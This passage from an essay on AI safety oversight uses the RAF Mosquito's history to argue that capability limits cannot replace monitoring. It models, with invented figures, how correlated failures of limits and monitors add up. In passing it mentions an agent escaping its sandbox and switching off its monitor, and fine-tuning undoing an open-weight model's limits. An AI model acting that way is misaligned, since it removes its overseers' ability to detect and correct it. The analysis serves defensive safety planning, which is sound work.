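The RAF removed one safeguard from the Mosquito, but a growing staff kept studying its bombers' losses, so the aircraft is not a precedent for doing without oversight. A developer who followed the RAF's example might stop checking every request for a particular harm, but would keep investigating incidents, sampling the system's work and testing whether the limit on its capabilities still held.

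Failures may be harder to notice with AI than they were for the RAF. When a Mosquito failed to return, its squadron knew by the next morning. If a chatbot helps someone plan a crime, no such loss alerts the developer, and a developer that isn't monitoring may take the lack of warning as proof that the limit on capabilities works.

### What prompted the change of June 1943

The histories attribute the Mosquitos' move to night bombing to changes in the RAF's organisation, not to No. 2 Group's 5 percent loss rate. A move prompted by losses would have supported this argument better. NZETC links the change to the reorganisation of the RAF for the invasion of Europe, and says the Mosquitos' casualties "were not heavy" for such dangerous work. Webster and Frankland describe the departure of No. 2 Group's light bombers as part of Bomber Command's shift towards an almost entirely heavy force, with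 a small but "highly valuable" number of Mosquitos.

When Sir Arthur Harris kept the two Mosquito squadrons, he already had evidence they would be useful at night. Mosquitos with the Oboe navigation system had gone into action in December 1942, and No. 105 Squadron had tried a few night raids on German ports while it was still in No. 2 Group. Losses by day may have influenced him too, but neither history says so. The great fall in the loss rate may have been mostly a lucky side effect of a decision commanders made for other reasons.

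The squadron's earlier switch to raids at dusk is not a clear case either. History of War attributes it to growing experience and a new commander, without mentioning a review of losses.

Losses did make Bomber Command change its plans in 1944, when it was flying heavy bombers with turrets. Dyson recalls that it lost 9 of 444 bombers, or 2 percent, in the first of 16 attacks on Berlin, in November 1943. In the last, in March, it lost 72 of 791, or 9 percent. It stopped flying so deep into Germany only after losing 94 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg a week later. By then it had lost 492 bombers in the Berlin raids alone.

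Harris had the figures that winter, but he believed that destroying Berlin could win the war, and he continued the raids until the losses were plainly too high to sustain. Dyson's finding that experience did not protect crews had no effect, because the Command never accepted it. Good records are therefore only part of oversight. An AI company that collects thousands of incident reports still needs someone willing to stop a profitable product because of them.

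### When both safeguards fail together

If a limit can't replace oversight, a developer may want both, and the benefit of having both is easy to overestimate. Suppose a limit fails in 2 percent of the cases in which someone tries to get past it, and monitoring misses 20 percent of those failures. Then:

undetected failures = 2% × 20% = 0.4%

Monitoring has cut undetected failures to a fifth. But suppose that whatever defeats the limit also defeats the monitoring 80 percent of the time:

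undetected failures = 2% × 80% = 1.6%

These are invented figures, but they show how much depends on whether the two safeguards fail for the same reasons. For 10,000 attempts they give:

| | Failures that monitoring detects | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | 0 | 200 |
| Limit, with monitoring that misses 20% | 160 | 40 |
| Limit, with monitoring that misses 80% | 40 | 160 |

In a more extreme example from Dung and Mai, ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe through training or design and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that make one fail also make others fail. They did not include monitoring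 in the comparison, but they think it is a promising extra layer because it works so differently.

There is good reason to combine monitoring with a limit, but the two won't necessarily fail independently. A developer might use the same list of dangerous subjects to filter the training data and to train the monitoring classifier, so both would miss any subject left off the list. An agent that is good enough at breaking software to leave its sandbox may also be able to switch off the monitor. Similarly, a jet fast enough to catch a Mosquito would have given a gunner on board very little time to aim.

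AI companies increasingly use AI models to write software, defend it and test it, which makes shared failures more likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if similar models do all three jobs, they may share blind spots, so one could introduce a flaw that the others would struggle to find. It cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. If this continues, the 80 percent case will become more realistic.

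Ordinary tests can overstate how much protection a monitor adds to a limit. A monitor that misses 20 percent of all attacks may miss a much larger share of those that get past the limit, because these tend to come from the most skilled attackers. Developers should therefore measure the monitor on cases where the limit has failed, even though there may be few of them.

The most accurate monitor is not always the best one to add. Suppose one monitor misses 10 percent of attacks in general but 80 percent of those that defeat the limit, while a cruder one misses half in both cases. The cruder monitor reduces undetected failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, while the other reduces them only to 1.6 percent. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often prioritize methods that fail in different conditions from existing ones, even if those methods are less reliable.

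Poor monitoring also shows the developer that the limit is failing, a benefit that the percentages of undetected failures leave out. If the limit fails 200 times in 10,000 attempts, a monitor that misses 80 percent of those failures still detects 40 that the developer would otherwise not see.

### When a limit can stand alone

A developer can do without monitoring for a particular harm if undetected failures of the limit are acceptable. At 10,000 attempts a year, a 2 percent failure rate means 200 failures a year. That may be tolerable if each failure produces a rude poem, but not if one could start an epidemic.

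The case for replacing oversight with limits on capabilities is strongest for a narrow system, which has fewer ways to fail and is easier to test. A program that can only mark suspicious areas on a scan does not need a monitor to stop it from hacking, but someone still needs to check for missed tumours, because limiting the program's purpose does not stop it from missing them.

The margin also has to be stable. A missing network cable gives a stable margin, but a model's lack of virology capability may not, since fine-tuning can undo it. The Mosquito's margin was never stable, and the RAF could accept this only because it could change the aircraft's height, route and targets when the enemy improved.

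If one of these conditions is missing, the developer needs to monitor the product or build a less ambitious one. A general agent trained on filtered data does not meet the condition of narrowness and probably does not meet that of stability, and for the worst harms its failures are not tolerable either. Even where a limit is enough without monitoring, someone has to check after each update that the limit still holds.

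The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have this choice. Its monitoring misses every failure, so whenever the limit fails, the failure goes undetected. To match the closed model's 0.4 percent rate of undetected failures in the first example, the open model's limit would have to fail a fifth as often.

Even that understates the difference, because the 2 percent describes separate attempts by people who each start with the limit in place. After one attempt succeeds, someone can share a copy without the limit, and the failure rate is 100 percent for everyone who downloads it. Before releasing the weights, the developer therefore has to judge the limit by whether the most capable likely attacker will succeed even once.
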